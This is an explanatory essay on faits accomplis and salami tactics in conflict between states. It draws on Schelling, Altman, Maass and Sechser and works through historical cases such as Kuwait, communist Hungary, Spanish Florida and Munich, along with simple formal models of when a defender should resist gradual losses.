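# Salami tactics and faits accomplis: gaining ground without open coercion

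## Three ways to take something from an opponent

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that one party takes without the other's consent, hoping that the other will accept the loss rather than escalate. Salami tactics are a series of small gains of this kind that may add up to something the loser would never have given up all at once. Both terms are used mostly in the study of conflict between states, where the thing taken is often an island or a strip of borderland. The existing arrangement is called the status quo. The party that wants to change it in its own favor is the challenger, and the party that would lose by the change is the defender.

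Much of the vocabulary on this subject goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) treated military force as a way of bargaining. Schelling wrote mainly about threats, and later scholars largely did the same. The political scientist Dan Altman (2018) objected in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* that this emphasis obscures a common way of getting things, and he used the example of a robbery to explain the alternatives.

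### The robber and the wallet

A criminal with a gun comes across a man holding a wallet. He can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can demand the wallet and threaten to shoot, so that the man hands it over, which is coercion. Or he can carry out a fait accompli by snatching the wallet and betting that the man will not attack an armed robber to get it back.

The robber gets the wallet in all three cases, but the victim's role differs. If the robber kills him, the victim has no decision to make. If the robber threatens him, the robbery works only if the victim hands over the wallet. If the wallet is already gone, the victim can only decide whether to start a fight.

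In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion as the difference between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you." Brute force only has to overcome the opponent's strength, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion exploits the opponent's wishes, so it needs a victim who has something to lose, understands the demand and believes that giving in will end the danger. It works best when the coercer holds the violence back. A kidnapper who kills the hostage, for example, has nothing left to bargain with.

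Coercion in this sense covers two kinds of threat. Deterrence discourages an opponent from changing the status quo. A defender can also deter without threatening to hurt anyone, by making the gain look too hard to take or hold. Compellence, a term Schelling coined in *The Art of Commitment*, is a threat meant to make the opponent change the status quo. In Schelling's example, a driver who parks across the road deters the next driver just by staying there, since the next driver has to decide whether to collide. To compel the first driver to move, the second must approach too fast to stop, while still leaving the first time to get out of the way.

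Compellence usually needs a first move, a deadline and a clear stopping point, since a demand to "go back" leaves open how far. Yielding to a compellent threat also requires a visible act, whereas a state that backs off from an attack can pretend it never meant to make one, as Biddle (2020) observed in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military readers. Compellence therefore has a modest record of success. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and backed the demand with a threat of force. The target complied in full in 87 of them, about 41 percent. Biddle cites a review of five studies that put the success rate at about 35 percent.

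Either kind of threat depends on credibility, meaning that the target has to believe the threatener is able and willing to carry it out. Convincing the target of ability is often easier than convincing it of willingness. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France.

The meanings of these terms vary across the literature. Some scholars use "coercion" to mean only compellence, and Biddle found an unpublished draft of American military doctrine that used "compellence" for what Schelling called brute force.

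### What makes a seizure a fait accompli

Altman defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that a challenger imposes on an adversary without asking, hoping the adversary will give way instead of escalating. Because the challenger acts alone, the definition excludes purchases, treaties and concessions made under threat. The gain must come at the expense of someone who has a reason to object. It must also be limited, or the loser will have little left to protect by staying quiet. The challenger's aim of avoiding war distinguishes a fait accompli from brute force, which a state uses to win a war.

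A fait accompli doesn't require a credible threat beforehand. A robber known for never shooting is unlikely to get wallets by demanding them, but he can still snatch them. His reputation starts to matter when the victim decides whether to chase him. Altman likewise argues that a state doesn't need credibility to make a gain, but that credibility helps it keep control afterwards.

The seizure also shifts the burden of escalation from the challenger to the defender, who would now have to be the one to start a fight. The political scientist Richard Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, quotes an older formulation by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing: "The former defender is now the potential challenger." Schelling borrowed a phrase from accident law, the "last clear chance," for the position of the party that can still avert a collision when the other no longer can. He argued that the advantage in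 strategy often goes to the side that arranges things to its liking and leaves the last clear chance to the other.

Sechser's rules for classifying threats show what a challenger gains by seizing territory instead of demanding it. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on the island of Imia, which Turks call Kardak, each warning the other to drop its claim. Sechser left these warnings out of his collection of compellent threats. The seizure had come first, so the other side could comply by doing nothing, which made the threats deterrent. A challenger who demands an island has to compel the defender to give it up. After a seizure, the challenger only has to deter the defender from retaking it, and the defender has to compel the challenger to give it back. If compellence is harder than deterrence, as most scholars in the field believe, seizing the island first gives the challenger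 the easier task and leaves the defender with the harder one.

But the two sides may disagree about what the status quo was. Sechser cites a dispute over American threats against China in the 1950s. The United States saw them as deterring an attack on Taiwan, while China saw them as compellent, an attempt to force it to accept its own division. Sechser classifies threats by the material facts at the time they were made, without judging who ought to own what. This makes the classification consistent, though neither side in a territorial dispute is likely to find it fair.

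### Kuwait, 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and took all of it. Altman uses the invasion as his example of brute force, which it plainly was toward Kuwait, since Iraq was not hoping that the Kuwaiti government would tolerate a limited loss. But the United States had lost no territory, its forces were intact, and it could either accept the conquest or fight to undo it. If Saddam Hussein was betting that it would accept, the invasion was also a fait accompli toward Washington. The concepts allow one act to be both, toward different states. Schelling noted a similar difference in the bombing of 1940, which was pure terror to Londoners but a drag on transport and work to Churchill's government.

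Saddam may have been betting that the United States would accept the invasion, and American officials had given him some grounds to think so. On July 24 a State Department spokeswoman told reporters that the United States had no defense treaty with Kuwait and no special commitment to it, and an assistant secretary of state told a congressional committee much the same two days before the invasion, according to MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1991). A week before the invasion the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam that her government took "no position" on his dispute with the Kuwaitis. The Washington Institute's *Saddam's Strategy* (1990), written during the crisis, concluded that the American reaction had surprised him, but it inferred his thinking from American policy.

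Research using Iraqi records has complicated this interpretation. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) disputes the familiar account that Saddam misjudged the moment and assumed the United States would tolerate the invasion. It argues that by the summer of 1990 he had concluded that Kuwait's overproduction of oil was part of an American-led plot to weaken Iraq ahead of an Israeli strike, and that he invaded to break up the plot. *Saddam Hussein and the US Origins of the First Gulf War*, a paper in Colorado College's digital archive, goes further, claiming he knew that the Americans would respond quickly and forcefully. The support for that claim is weaker. The paper quotes two researchers on how hostile Saddam thought the United States was, but he could have believed this and still doubted that it would go to war over Kuwait. Whatever he expected, the invasion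 was brute force against Kuwait. It is plausible that it was also a fait accompli toward the United States, but that depends on what he believed about the American response, which historians still dispute.

The American response illustrates the remaining terms. In Biddle's account, the United States sent troops to the region in 1990 to deter Iraq from entering Saudi Arabia, and its air strikes on Iraq in January 1991 served largely to compel Iraq to leave Kuwait. Both were backed by a ground invasion that would drive the Iraqi army out by brute force if it stayed.

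### Failed threats, open seizures and expected wars

Sechser records the American demand on Iraq as a failed threat, and records separately that the United States got what it wanted by force. The same method works for a challenger who demands a province, is refused and then occupies a corner of it. The gain is classified by the action that produced it, which here is the occupation. The demand was failed coercion, while the occupation is a fait accompli if the challenger hopes the defender will let it stand, and brute force if he means to beat the defender's army. The failed demand may still have put him at a disadvantage, because it warned the defender.

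Surprise makes a fait accompli easier to carry out, but a slow grab in plain view can also qualify. Altman says only that a fait accompli often exploits surprise. China's island-building in the Spratlys, a disputed archipelago in the South China Sea, was open enough for Rex Tillerson, the incoming American secretary of state, to tell a Senate hearing in January 2017 that it had to stop. Altman asks his audience whether the building was coercion or a fait accompli. By his own definition it fits the second much better, because China did not need anyone to hand anything over. It built the islands and left its rivals to put up with the result or attack it.

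A challenger who expects the defender to fight, and who takes ground as the opening move of a campaign, is using brute force rather than attempting a fait accompli. Cases in between are harder to classify. Altman calls calculated risk central to the fait accompli, so a challenger who sees, say, a one-in-five chance of war is still attempting one. So is a challenger who fully expects a response short of war. Maass allows for a state that goes ahead knowing its rival will retaliate, and he counts economic sanctions as retaliation. Even when war breaks out, the challenger may not have expected it. Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956 was a fait accompli that went wrong, since it was followed by an Israeli invasion that he probably had not meant to bring on, as Jackson (2016) remarks in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*.

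### The gun in the robber's other hand

Calling any of this taking without coercion may seem odd, since the robber who snatches the wallet is still holding a gun, and the gun is much of the reason the victim stands still. Schelling wrote, "Whether spoken or not, the threat is usually there." He pointed out that after the American army reached Mexico City in 1847, it did not have to explain what it could do to the city.

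But the silent threat in a fait accompli deters the victim from trying to get the wallet back. It did not get him to hand the wallet over. Sechser gives a reason why unspoken threats so often take this form. "Do not invade or I will attack you" can be understood without being said, whereas a demand for a specific action is hard to convey by hints. An opponent can therefore take something without coercion but usually relies on coercion to keep it, so the phrase "without open coercion" is accurate if it means that any coercion is unspoken.

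A fait accompli can still involve a threat on the spot. Frontier guards who lay down their rifles before a larger force have yielded to a threat, whether or not their government received one. Jackson does not define faits accomplis by the absence of a threat. He classifies them as coercive or non-coercive, and as gradual or decisive. Nasser's nationalization was decisive and non-coercive. North Korea's long run of small, violent provocations against the US-South Korean alliance was gradual and menacing.

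### Slices, gray zones and hybrid wars

Jackson's gradual kind is roughly what Schelling called salami tactics. Maass gives the term four features: an enduring rivalry, the use of faits accomplis, a scope small enough in each case to avoid major retaliation, and the prospect of doing it again. The last feature separates salami tactics from a single grab, so Maass excludes China's recovery of Hong Kong, for example, as an isolated episode. He also treats salami tactics as a policy rather than an outcome, so a challenger who took one slice, meant to take more and then met resistance was still using them. The definition is reasonable but hard for a defender to apply, because at the first slice he cannot tell whether the challenger means to take more.

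Two broader labels often cover the same events. "Hybrid warfare" means a blend of conventional and irregular operations, possibly with non-state fighters and many other means. "Gray zone" conflict means attempts to revise the status quo by unconventional methods somewhere between peace and war. Jackson suspects that "gray zone" caught on because officials were worried about something scholars had barely categorized. Maass grants that both terms draw attention to how much aggressors now rely on means short of war, but he finds them too broad to yield precise policy advice.

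The complaint is fair, because a label that covers everything from naval patrols to election interference does not identify any particular decision the defender has to make. The term "fait accompli" identifies one, since the defender has already lost something and must either accept the loss or be the one to escalate. The narrower term also covers cases that the broad ones fit badly, such as Nasser's nationalization of the canal, which involved no irregular fighters and left no doubt about who was responsible. Another is the American absorption of Spanish Florida in the 1810s, one of Maass's two main examples of salami tactics.

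## Why a defender may let many small losses pass

Spain lost Florida to the United States in pieces between 1810 and 1819 and never went to war to keep it. Each such concession may be sensible when it comes, even if the defender can look weak or short-sighted. Suppose the defender holds something worth 100, a challenger takes it in ten slices of 10, and resisting any slice does the defender 15 worth of harm. That harm is greater than the value of any single slice but less than a sixth of the value of the whole. Whether the defender should resist therefore depends on what its resistance would save besides the current slice.

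### Rákosi's salami

The name of the tactic comes from Hungary. In the election of November 1945 the Communist Party won 17 percent of the vote and the Smallholders' Party 56 percent, yet by 1948 the Communists controlled the state. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, explained how in a February 1952 lecture to a party training course, translated into English as *How we took over Hungary* (Rákosi 1952). He said the party started with modest claims wherever it could, so that its opponents would not join forces. It asked for government control of the banks before it asked to nationalize the largest ones, and it nationalized industry in four or five stages. It also made the Smallholders expel their supposed reactionaries a few at a time, including 21 deputies in March 1946. Rákosi said the party called this work "Salami Tactics."

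The lecture is good evidence that Rákosi used the phrase in 1952, but not that he invented it. *Salami and Reparations* quotes another translation, "In those days this was called 'salami tactics,'" which is closer to the Hungarian, where the verb means "they called." The image was already in use by June 1947, when *Time* reported that people in Budapest were saying "Rakosi has eaten the last of the salami," according to an *Oxford English Dictionary* quotation on Barry Popik's page *Salami Tactics*. The historian Norman Stone has suggested that the phrase came from Zoltán Pfeiffer, an anti-communist opponent of Rákosi.

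The best-known version of the saying is less well documented. In April 1952 TIME quoted Rákosi as recommending "demanding a little more each day," the way one cuts a salami into thin slices. That sentence is not in the English translation of the lecture, where Rákosi mentions salami only in connection with the Smallholders. The magazine, or whoever supplied its text, may have combined the Smallholders passage with the one about the banks.

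The Hungarian case also fits the modern definition badly. The Communists mostly made demands and the Smallholders gave in, so this was gradual coercion rather than a series of faits accomplis. The Communists had the Soviet army behind them, and Soviet authorities arrested the Smallholders' secretary-general, Béla Kovács, in 1947. Rákosi's party did not gain all its power gradually, either. He said that it had firmly held the state security police from the day the force was founded and had never considered sharing control.

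### Getting into the water by degrees

Schelling joked that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades at the same depth, then a little deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

The parents' rule fails because they never said exactly what counted as being in the water, and no step is very different from the one before it. Most commitments between states have the same weakness. Nobody can define them in every detail, and enforcing them against every small breach would be too burdensome. Schelling compared this to people who guard their rights jealously but still settle out of court because a lawsuit is expensive. A country will not start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers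 wander across its border. A commitment does not operate below some level of trespass, and usually nobody knows exactly what that level is.

A challenger can look for that level with a probe, a small step it can take back, such as stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If the defender objects, the challenger says the trespass was accidental or unauthorized. If the defender does nothing, the challenger has a precedent and repeats the step on a larger scale. The excuse gives the defender less reason to react and lets the challenger retreat without appearing to back down. Schelling thought the communist states' use of "volunteers" in foreign conflicts usually served this purpose.

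### A model of the two decisions

Under Maass's definition, the defender has reason to fight even over a minor loss, because the two sides are rivals and the attacker may repeat the tactic, but also has reason to let the loss go, because each step is limited in scope. Maass wrote a formal model to weigh these reasons against each other.

In the model the challenger first decides whether to carry out a fait accompli, and the defender then decides whether to accept it. Retaliation can mean sanctions as well as war, an option missing from many earlier models, including the political scientist Ahmer Tarar's model of military faits accomplis. The model uses these quantities:

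| Symbol | Meaning | In the ten-slice example |
|---|---|---|
| i | influence the challenger gains and the defender loses | 10 |
| r | cost to the defender of retaliating | 15 |
| v | probability that retaliation reverses the gain | 1 at first, later 1/2 |
| xR | further losses the defender expects if it accepts | depends on its beliefs |
| xS | further gains the challenger expects | depends on its plans |
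| c | cost to the challenger of the fait accompli | not needed yet |
| u | punishment that retaliation inflicts on the challenger | not needed yet |
| p | probability that the defender accepts | not needed yet |

A defender who accepts loses i and expects to lose xR later. A defender who retaliates pays r and suffers the same losses only if the retaliation fails. It should therefore accept when

r > v(i + xR)

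or, in words, when retaliating costs more than the losses it can be expected to prevent. The challenger should go ahead when

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + xS) > c + (1 − p)u

The left side is what the challenger hopes to gain, multiplied by its chance of keeping it. The right side is what it loses by taking the step, plus the punishment it expects.

A challenger who is sure that the defender will accept only needs i + xS to exceed c. Maass combines that condition with the defender's to get

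r > v(c + xR − xS)

The combined formula shows the direction of each factor's effect, but it no longer contains i, so it can hold even when the defender should retaliate. Suppose r is 15, v is 1, c is 2, and i, xR and xS are all 10. The formula holds, since 15 is more than 2. But the defender would lose 20 by accepting and only 15 by retaliating, so it should retaliate. Deciding a particular case therefore requires checking the two separate conditions.

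The challenger may also go ahead even when it expects retaliation. With p at zero, its condition becomes (1 − v)(i + xS) > c + u, which it can meet if the prize is large and the defender is unlikely to reverse the gain. The combined condition for this case, i + xS − c − u > r + v(xS − xR), has the same limitation. Maass uses this scenario to explain why Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 even though it probably expected sanctions.

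### How likely is the next slice?

In the ten-slice example, let q be the probability that another slice follows each one the defender accepts. Suppose for now that resistance always restores the slice and ends the campaign. A defender who accepts every slice loses 10 immediately and expects to lose another 10q + 10q² + 10q³ and so on, for a total of about 10/(1 − q) over a long campaign. This is more than the 15 lost by resisting if q is above about 1/3.

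If resistance works only half the time, it prevents half of the expected loss. Resistance is then worthwhile only if the expected loss is above 30, which requires q to be above about 2/3.

| Chance that another slice follows | Expected total loss from accepting | Loss prevented if resistance works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 13 | 7 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3/4 | 38 | 19 |
| 9/10 | 65 | 33 |
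| 1 | 100 | 50 |

The defender has to act on its estimate of q, and the challenger can try to keep that estimate low. If the true figure is 9/10 but the defender believes it is 1/4, the defender will accept the first slice to save 15, at the start of a campaign that would leave it 65 worse off on average if it never changed its mind. The challenger therefore has good reason to present each gain as its last. Maass gives the example of Hitler, who justified the annexation of Austria by national self-determination, a principle that many people accepted and that seemed to limit his aims. A challenger may also blame private citizens or a lost patrol.

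The challenger's assurances become less convincing with each slice, because each one is evidence that the earlier assurances were false. A sensible defender should therefore raise its estimate of q. Leaders in a rivalry also tend to assume the worst about the other side, as Maass notes, so the challenger is rarely trusted to begin with. But the defender cannot wait indefinitely for better evidence, because each loss leaves less to protect. When only two slices remain, q must be above 1/2 for resistance to be worthwhile, even if resistance always works. The last slice is worth only 10, so it never justifies spending 15 to resist.

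The challenger's other method is to make its gain hard to reverse. If resistance has less than a 15 percent chance of working, the defender should not try it, even when it is certain to lose all 100. This gives the challenger a reason to fortify a new position quickly. Maass adds a psychological reason. People who have just lost something tend to keep treating the old situation as normal, so their leaders may be willing to give up more than the loss is worth to get it back. The challenger wants to secure its hold before they decide whether to try.

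### Florida, slice by slice

Maass derives from his model five conditions under which salami tactics appeal to a challenger: retaliation would require a large sacrifice from the defender, the gain would be hard to reverse, the step itself requires little sacrifice, the defender has little fear of further losses, and the challenger expects more gains to follow. He finds all five in the American annexation of Florida, more than a century before nuclear weapons existed.

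Spain was too weak to fight a war. It had just been through a civil war, its American colonies were in revolt, and its hold on Florida depended on a handful of poorly defended forts. It hoped for help from the European powers, but in October 1818 the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, persuaded them to refuse Spain military aid. The American secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, knew how vulnerable Spain was. That December he threatened to recognize the rebellious Latin American republics, which Spain dreaded more than losing Florida.

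The American moves required little force. In 1810 President James Madison sent one agent, William Wykoff, to tell the residents of West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they broke with Spain. Rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge in September, and Madison annexed the surrounding district a month later. Another agent, George Mathews, gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians and took the border town of Fernandina and Amelia Island in March 1812. Mobile surrendered to American forces without a fight in 1813. In the largest operation, General Andrew Jackson invaded in 1818 with more than 1,000 men and seized every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. The garrisons at St. Marks and Pensacola gave up without fighting.

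American presidents disowned much of this but kept the benefit. Madison disavowed Mathews when Britain protested, but told the governor of Georgia not to make the rebels return the territory. His successor, James Monroe, rebuked Jackson firmly enough to convince the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, that the general had acted on his own. Adams then used Jackson's conquests as leverage, warning Onís that unless they settled soon, Spain would have no Florida left to give.

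In 1819 Spain agreed to cede Florida. In return, it most wanted a firm border between the United States and Spanish Mexico to protect against further American encroachment. According to Maass, Monroe and Adams knew that their country would probably violate that border eventually. In 1825 Adams instructed the American minister to Mexico to propose moving it.

A challenger does not need nuclear weapons to make retaliation too risky. The danger to the rest of its empire deterred Spain. Spain finally ceded Florida in a treaty signed under pressure rather than losing it through a fait accompli, though the seizures had left it little to bargain with. Maass chose Florida and his other case, Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine, because they fitted the model closely. Both cases show how the five conditions can work together, but not how often those conditions lead to salami tactics.

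### When resistance saves only one slice

The thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 depend on the generous assumption, shared by Maass's model, that a defender who resists successfully saves the current slice and all later ones. If resistance protects only the current slice, and the challenger will come back for the next one whatever happens, the defender loses 15 by resisting and saves only 10 each time. No slice is then worth defending, so the defender accepts ten losses in a row and ends up with nothing, though no single decision was a mistake.

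A binding commitment to resist could have saved all 100. A challenger that knew the defender would fight for every slice would expect only losses, so it would have no reason to begin. But the commitment has to bind, because the defender would lose 150 by fighting ten times, more than the whole object is worth, and would give up if it were free to reconsider. Schelling explained that states surround alliances with ceremony, attaching their honor and reputation to the promise, because they want it to be hard to get out of at short notice. A limit on the total taken would need the same backing as a promise to defend each slice.

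The German economist Reinhard Selten described the same problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has stores in twenty towns. In one town after another, a local merchant decides whether to open a competing shop, and if he does, the chain decides whether to start a price war or share the market. Sharing is more profitable in any single town, but a few price wars at the start might frighten off the other merchants.

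Selten reasoned backward from the twentieth and last town, where the chain has no later entrants to deter and so will share the market. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot change what happens in the twentieth, and the chain will share there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town, so the chain should never fight. Selten could find no flaw in this, but he wrote that if he had to run the chain he would fight the early entrants anyway, and that he would be surprised if it did not work.

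Two papers published in 1982 gave a reason to trust his instinct. *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, dropped the assumption that the merchants are certain how the chain will behave. Suppose the merchants think there is a small chance that the chain is stubborn and will always fight. If an ordinary chain shares the market in the first town, it reveals that it is not stubborn, and every later merchant will move in. If it fights, the merchants stay unsure. An ordinary chain therefore has a reason to imitate a stubborn one while it still has many towns to protect.

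Kreps and Wilson's result applies to the ten slices if each comes up once and the challenger loses 10 when an attempt fails. On the last slice an ordinary defender will give way, so the challenger holds off only if it thinks there is more than a 1/2 chance that the defender is stubborn. With two slices left, an ordinary defender may also resist, because resisting leaves it 5 worse off than accepting would but may save the last slice, worth 10. A chance above 1/4 is therefore enough to deter the challenger. The required chance halves with each additional slice remaining. A challenger who sees a 10 percent chance that the defender is stubborn will leave the first seven slices alone and try for the last three.

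Schelling had suggested something similar without the mathematics. A country that cannot honor every commitment in detail may still gain from a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable," since a challenger is less likely to look for loopholes if the defender sometimes reacts when it does not need to. He compared this to an occasional booby trap placed at random.

But reputation protects the defender less than the calculation implies. The challenger may have its own reputation for never giving up. Kreps and Wilson also studied the case in which each side is unsure of the other, which becomes a war of attrition where each holds out in the hope that the other will quit first. Deniable probes weaken the defender's incentive to respond too. If everyone can pretend that a trespass was an accident, the defender can overlook it without revealing much about how it would respond to a real challenge.

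### Slices that change who would win

So far each slice has been worth 10 and has had no effect on the next fight. But territory often does affect it, because a hill or a harbor may help whoever holds it take the rest. A defender may therefore have reason to fight at once rather than hand over the means of its own defeat. The political scientist James Fearon studied this problem in a 1997 paper, *Bargaining Over Objects That Influence Future Bargaining Power*. According to the summary in Good Authority's *'Salami tactics' in the East China Sea* (2013), he showed that states can settle such claims without war if each demand is small and does not strengthen the challenger too much. The challenger can gain much of the disputed territory this way.

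Suppose, for illustration, that the whole object is worth 100 a year. The defender has a 70 percent chance of winning a war for all of it, with war losses equivalent to 15 a year, so fighting now is worth 55 a year. If it gives up a slice worth 10 instead, it keeps 90 this year, which is 35 more than war would bring. Suppose also that losing the slice lowers its chance of winning to 63 percent. Fighting next year would then be worth 48 a year, 7 less than fighting now. The 35 gained this year offsets that loss for five years, so waiting is worthwhile if the defender looks no more than five years beyond the present one.

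If the slice is ten times thinner, it is worth 1 and lowers the chance of winning by 0.7 percentage points. The defender gains 44 this year by waiting and loses 0.7 in each later year, so fighting at once seems better only if it looks more than sixty years ahead. The following year it faces the same choice from a slightly weaker position, and the answer is much the same. Thin slices can therefore wear down even a defender who sees what is happening and cares about the future.

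The calculation changes if a single slice includes the mountain pass that protects everything else. Suppose losing it would cut the defender's chance of winning from 70 percent to 30. The defender would still gain 35 this year by waiting, but it would lose 40 in every later year, so it should fight now. A promise by the challenger not to use the pass would not help much, because nothing would stop the challenger from breaking it after taking the pass. Good Authority credits another political scientist, Robert Powell, with showing that taking a chunk of the salami can lead to war. It gives the example of China in the East China Sea, where declaring an air defense zone was a small step but occupying islands would be an obviously large one.

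Fearon's peaceful result has another exception. Maass cites Thomas Chadefaux's finding that it does not hold when the two states value the future differently.

Powell's *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (1996) deals with a defender that is getting weaker and does not know how much the challenger wants. If the challenger's aims are limited, the defender does better to concede than to fight. If they are unlimited, war is coming anyway, and the defender is better off fighting while it is still strong. Standing firm early improves its chances if war is unavoidable, but raises the risk of a war that concessions would have prevented.

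In the ten-slice example, suppose the challenger wants either one slice or all ten, and that resistance again ends the campaign. The defender can accept the first slice and resist if there is a second. If resisting always costs 15, waiting is the better plan unless the chance that the challenger wants all ten is above 1/3. If the delay raises the cost of resisting to 20, the threshold falls to 1/4. A defender who puts the chance at 30 percent should then resist the first slice, even though there is a 70 percent chance that the challenger would have stopped after one slice without resistance.

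A defender can reasonably concede ground gradually if it believes the challenger will probably stop, or if it has little hope of recovering what it has lost, provided that the next loss will not leave it much weaker. War becomes likely when the challenger reaches for something that would decide the next fight, or when the defender concludes that the demands will never end. The challenger cannot directly observe when the defender reaches that conclusion, and its earlier successes may mislead it about how much more the defender will take. Schelling thought the Soviet Union made this mistake in Cuba before the missile crisis of 1962, when it kept pushing further, apparently unaware that there was a limit to what the United States would tolerate.

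## How often states take land rather than demand it, and why

Altman (2017), in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, counted the territorial gains states made from 1918 to 2016 and recorded how they made them. States seized land by fait accompli 112 times, while only 13 publicly declared threats got a state to hand land over.

### What Altman counted

A land grab in Altman's data is a military deployment that seizes disputed territory with the intention of keeping it. This excludes raids, after which the troops go home, and attempts to conquer a whole state, which Altman treats as brute force. His 2018 comparison of land grabs with conquests of whole states also excluded overseas colonies.

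A coerced cession occurs when a state hands over territory in response to an explicit threat of force. The definition of a threat comes from Sechser, who excluded threats between states already at war, threats against rebel groups, and demands that a government only hinted at. He searched for cases in the two standard databases of international conflict, Militarized Interstate Disputes and International Crisis Behavior, and in older collections of case studies and encyclopedias of war.

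Earlier research had blurred the difference between demanding and taking. Sechser criticized a 1986 dataset that listed the Soviet Union as making a compellent threat in the Cuban missile crisis, although the Soviets had demanded nothing. They were building missile sites and hoped to finish before the Americans noticed. The same dataset treated every war as a failed threat, including the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria on Israel in 1973.

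Altman's totals differ slightly between the preprint of his paper and the published version:

| | Land grabs | Coerced cessions |
|---|---|---|
| Published version, 1918–2016 | 112 | 13 |
| Preprint, 1918–2015 | 105 | 12 |
| Preprint, since 1945 only | 75 | 1 |
| Preprint, gains held when the dispute ended | 52 | 12 |

One more year is unlikely to account for seven more grabs, so Altman probably revised some older cases too. The count since 1945 also varies. A speaker in the Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* said he had counted 65 cases. By either count, grabs since 1945 outnumber coerced cessions by dozens to one.

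### What became of the land

According to the preprint, 28 of the 105 seizures retaliated for an earlier one. The other 77 opened the contest, and 28 of those led to war, a failure rate of 36 percent if the aim was to avoid war. Islands were much safer to take. Of the 36 island seizures Altman counted since 1918, only the Falklands seizure led to war, and no third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them.

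When the dispute ended, the challenger still held the land in 52 of the 105 grabs and in all 12 cessions. The higher rate for cessions does not show that coercion is more reliable, because the data include a threat only if it worked, but include a grab once troops have occupied the land. A fair comparison would also have to include every demand that a defender refused.

About half of the gains of each kind survived for at least ten years, so the cessions did not last longer than the seizures. The Second World War undid some of the best-known cessions, including the one made at Munich.

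### Munich and the years around it

Eleven of the 12 cessions in the preprint came before 1945, clustered between 1937 and 1940. Altman counted 30 land grabs over the same period, covering the interwar years and the Second World War. So even then, states gained territory by coercion less often than by seizure, but coercion was still a real alternative.

Munich is the standard example. In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking border districts of Czechoslovakia, and threatened to invade if he did not get them by October 1. Britain and France agreed to the transfer at a conference that Czechoslovakia did not attend. The Czechoslovak government, abandoned by its French ally, gave way. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications along with the districts, and German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March.

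Other small states gave in to similar demands. Czechoslovakia ceded the district of Teschen to Poland in October 1938, Lithuania ceded Memel to Germany in March 1939, and Romania ceded Bessarabia to the Soviet Union in June 1940. States made more threats of every kind in these years. Sechser found more threat episodes in 1935–39 than in any other five-year period he studied.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that a compellent threat is more likely to work when the challenger could credibly seize the item in dispute and would lose little by carrying out the threat. Once Britain and France had stepped aside, Germany met both conditions. The victims of 1938 to 1940 also had reason to think that they could lose the whole country if they refused. Finland refused a Soviet demand for territory in 1939 and was invaded soon after.

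The conditions for that sort of threat became rarer after 1945, because states seldom tried to conquer whole countries. A government will have trouble extracting a province by threatening a large war that nobody expects it to start. This explanation is likely but not certain, because later leaders may have learned from Munich not to yield, and a dozen cases are too few to separate the two influences.

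The decline seems specific to land. Onishi (2023), in *Compellence and Coercive Diplomacy as a Response to Faits Accomplis*, a study published in Japanese, found that 33.3 percent of all compellent threats since the Second World War succeeded. Combined with Sechser's overall rate of 41 percent, this implies that about half of the earlier threats succeeded. That is a smaller decline than in coerced cessions of land, which nearly disappeared.

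### Conquest since 1945

Attempts to take whole states became rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier studies had recognized. Altman (2020) based this finding on more complete data in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, and used it to dispute many scholars' view that a "territorial integrity norm," a shared expectation that states will not change borders by force, had ended most conquest.

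Before 1945 a challenger often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. More recent challengers have usually seized a small area first and then tried to avoid war. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a seizure is less likely to provoke a fight. Seizures of such places have not declined. Altman concludes that states have been avoiding aggression likely to lead to war, rather than avoiding border changes.

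If a norm against taking territory were the main reason large conquests have declined, it should have discouraged small seizures too. A defender of the norm could reply that it is weaker for uninhabited rocks than for cities, and that challengers choose the rocks partly because other governments will object less. The decline fits both explanations, but the persistence of small seizures counts against any claim that the norm protects all territory equally.

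Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the research to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. This total is not directly comparable with the published article's 112 land grabs, because it covers eight more years and a broader category. According to *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth's Dickey Center, where he was once a postdoctoral fellow, the fait accompli has become the main form of conquest, and miscalculated faits accomplis have sparked many of the wars since 1945.

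### Does seizing work better, or do states just do it more?

Altman counted gains, and the number of gains depends on both how often states try a method and how often it works. If states had threatened their neighbors over land only 20 times since 1918, 13 cessions would be a high success rate.

States made many more threats than that. Sechser found territorial demands in 123 of his 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001, which makes territory the most common subject of compellent threats. States have therefore threatened over land about as often as they have grabbed it. Some of these threats came from the victims of grabs, as when Britain demanded that Argentina leave the Falklands. Even so, threats over land are common enough that a reluctance to make them cannot be the main reason for the large difference between 112 and 13.

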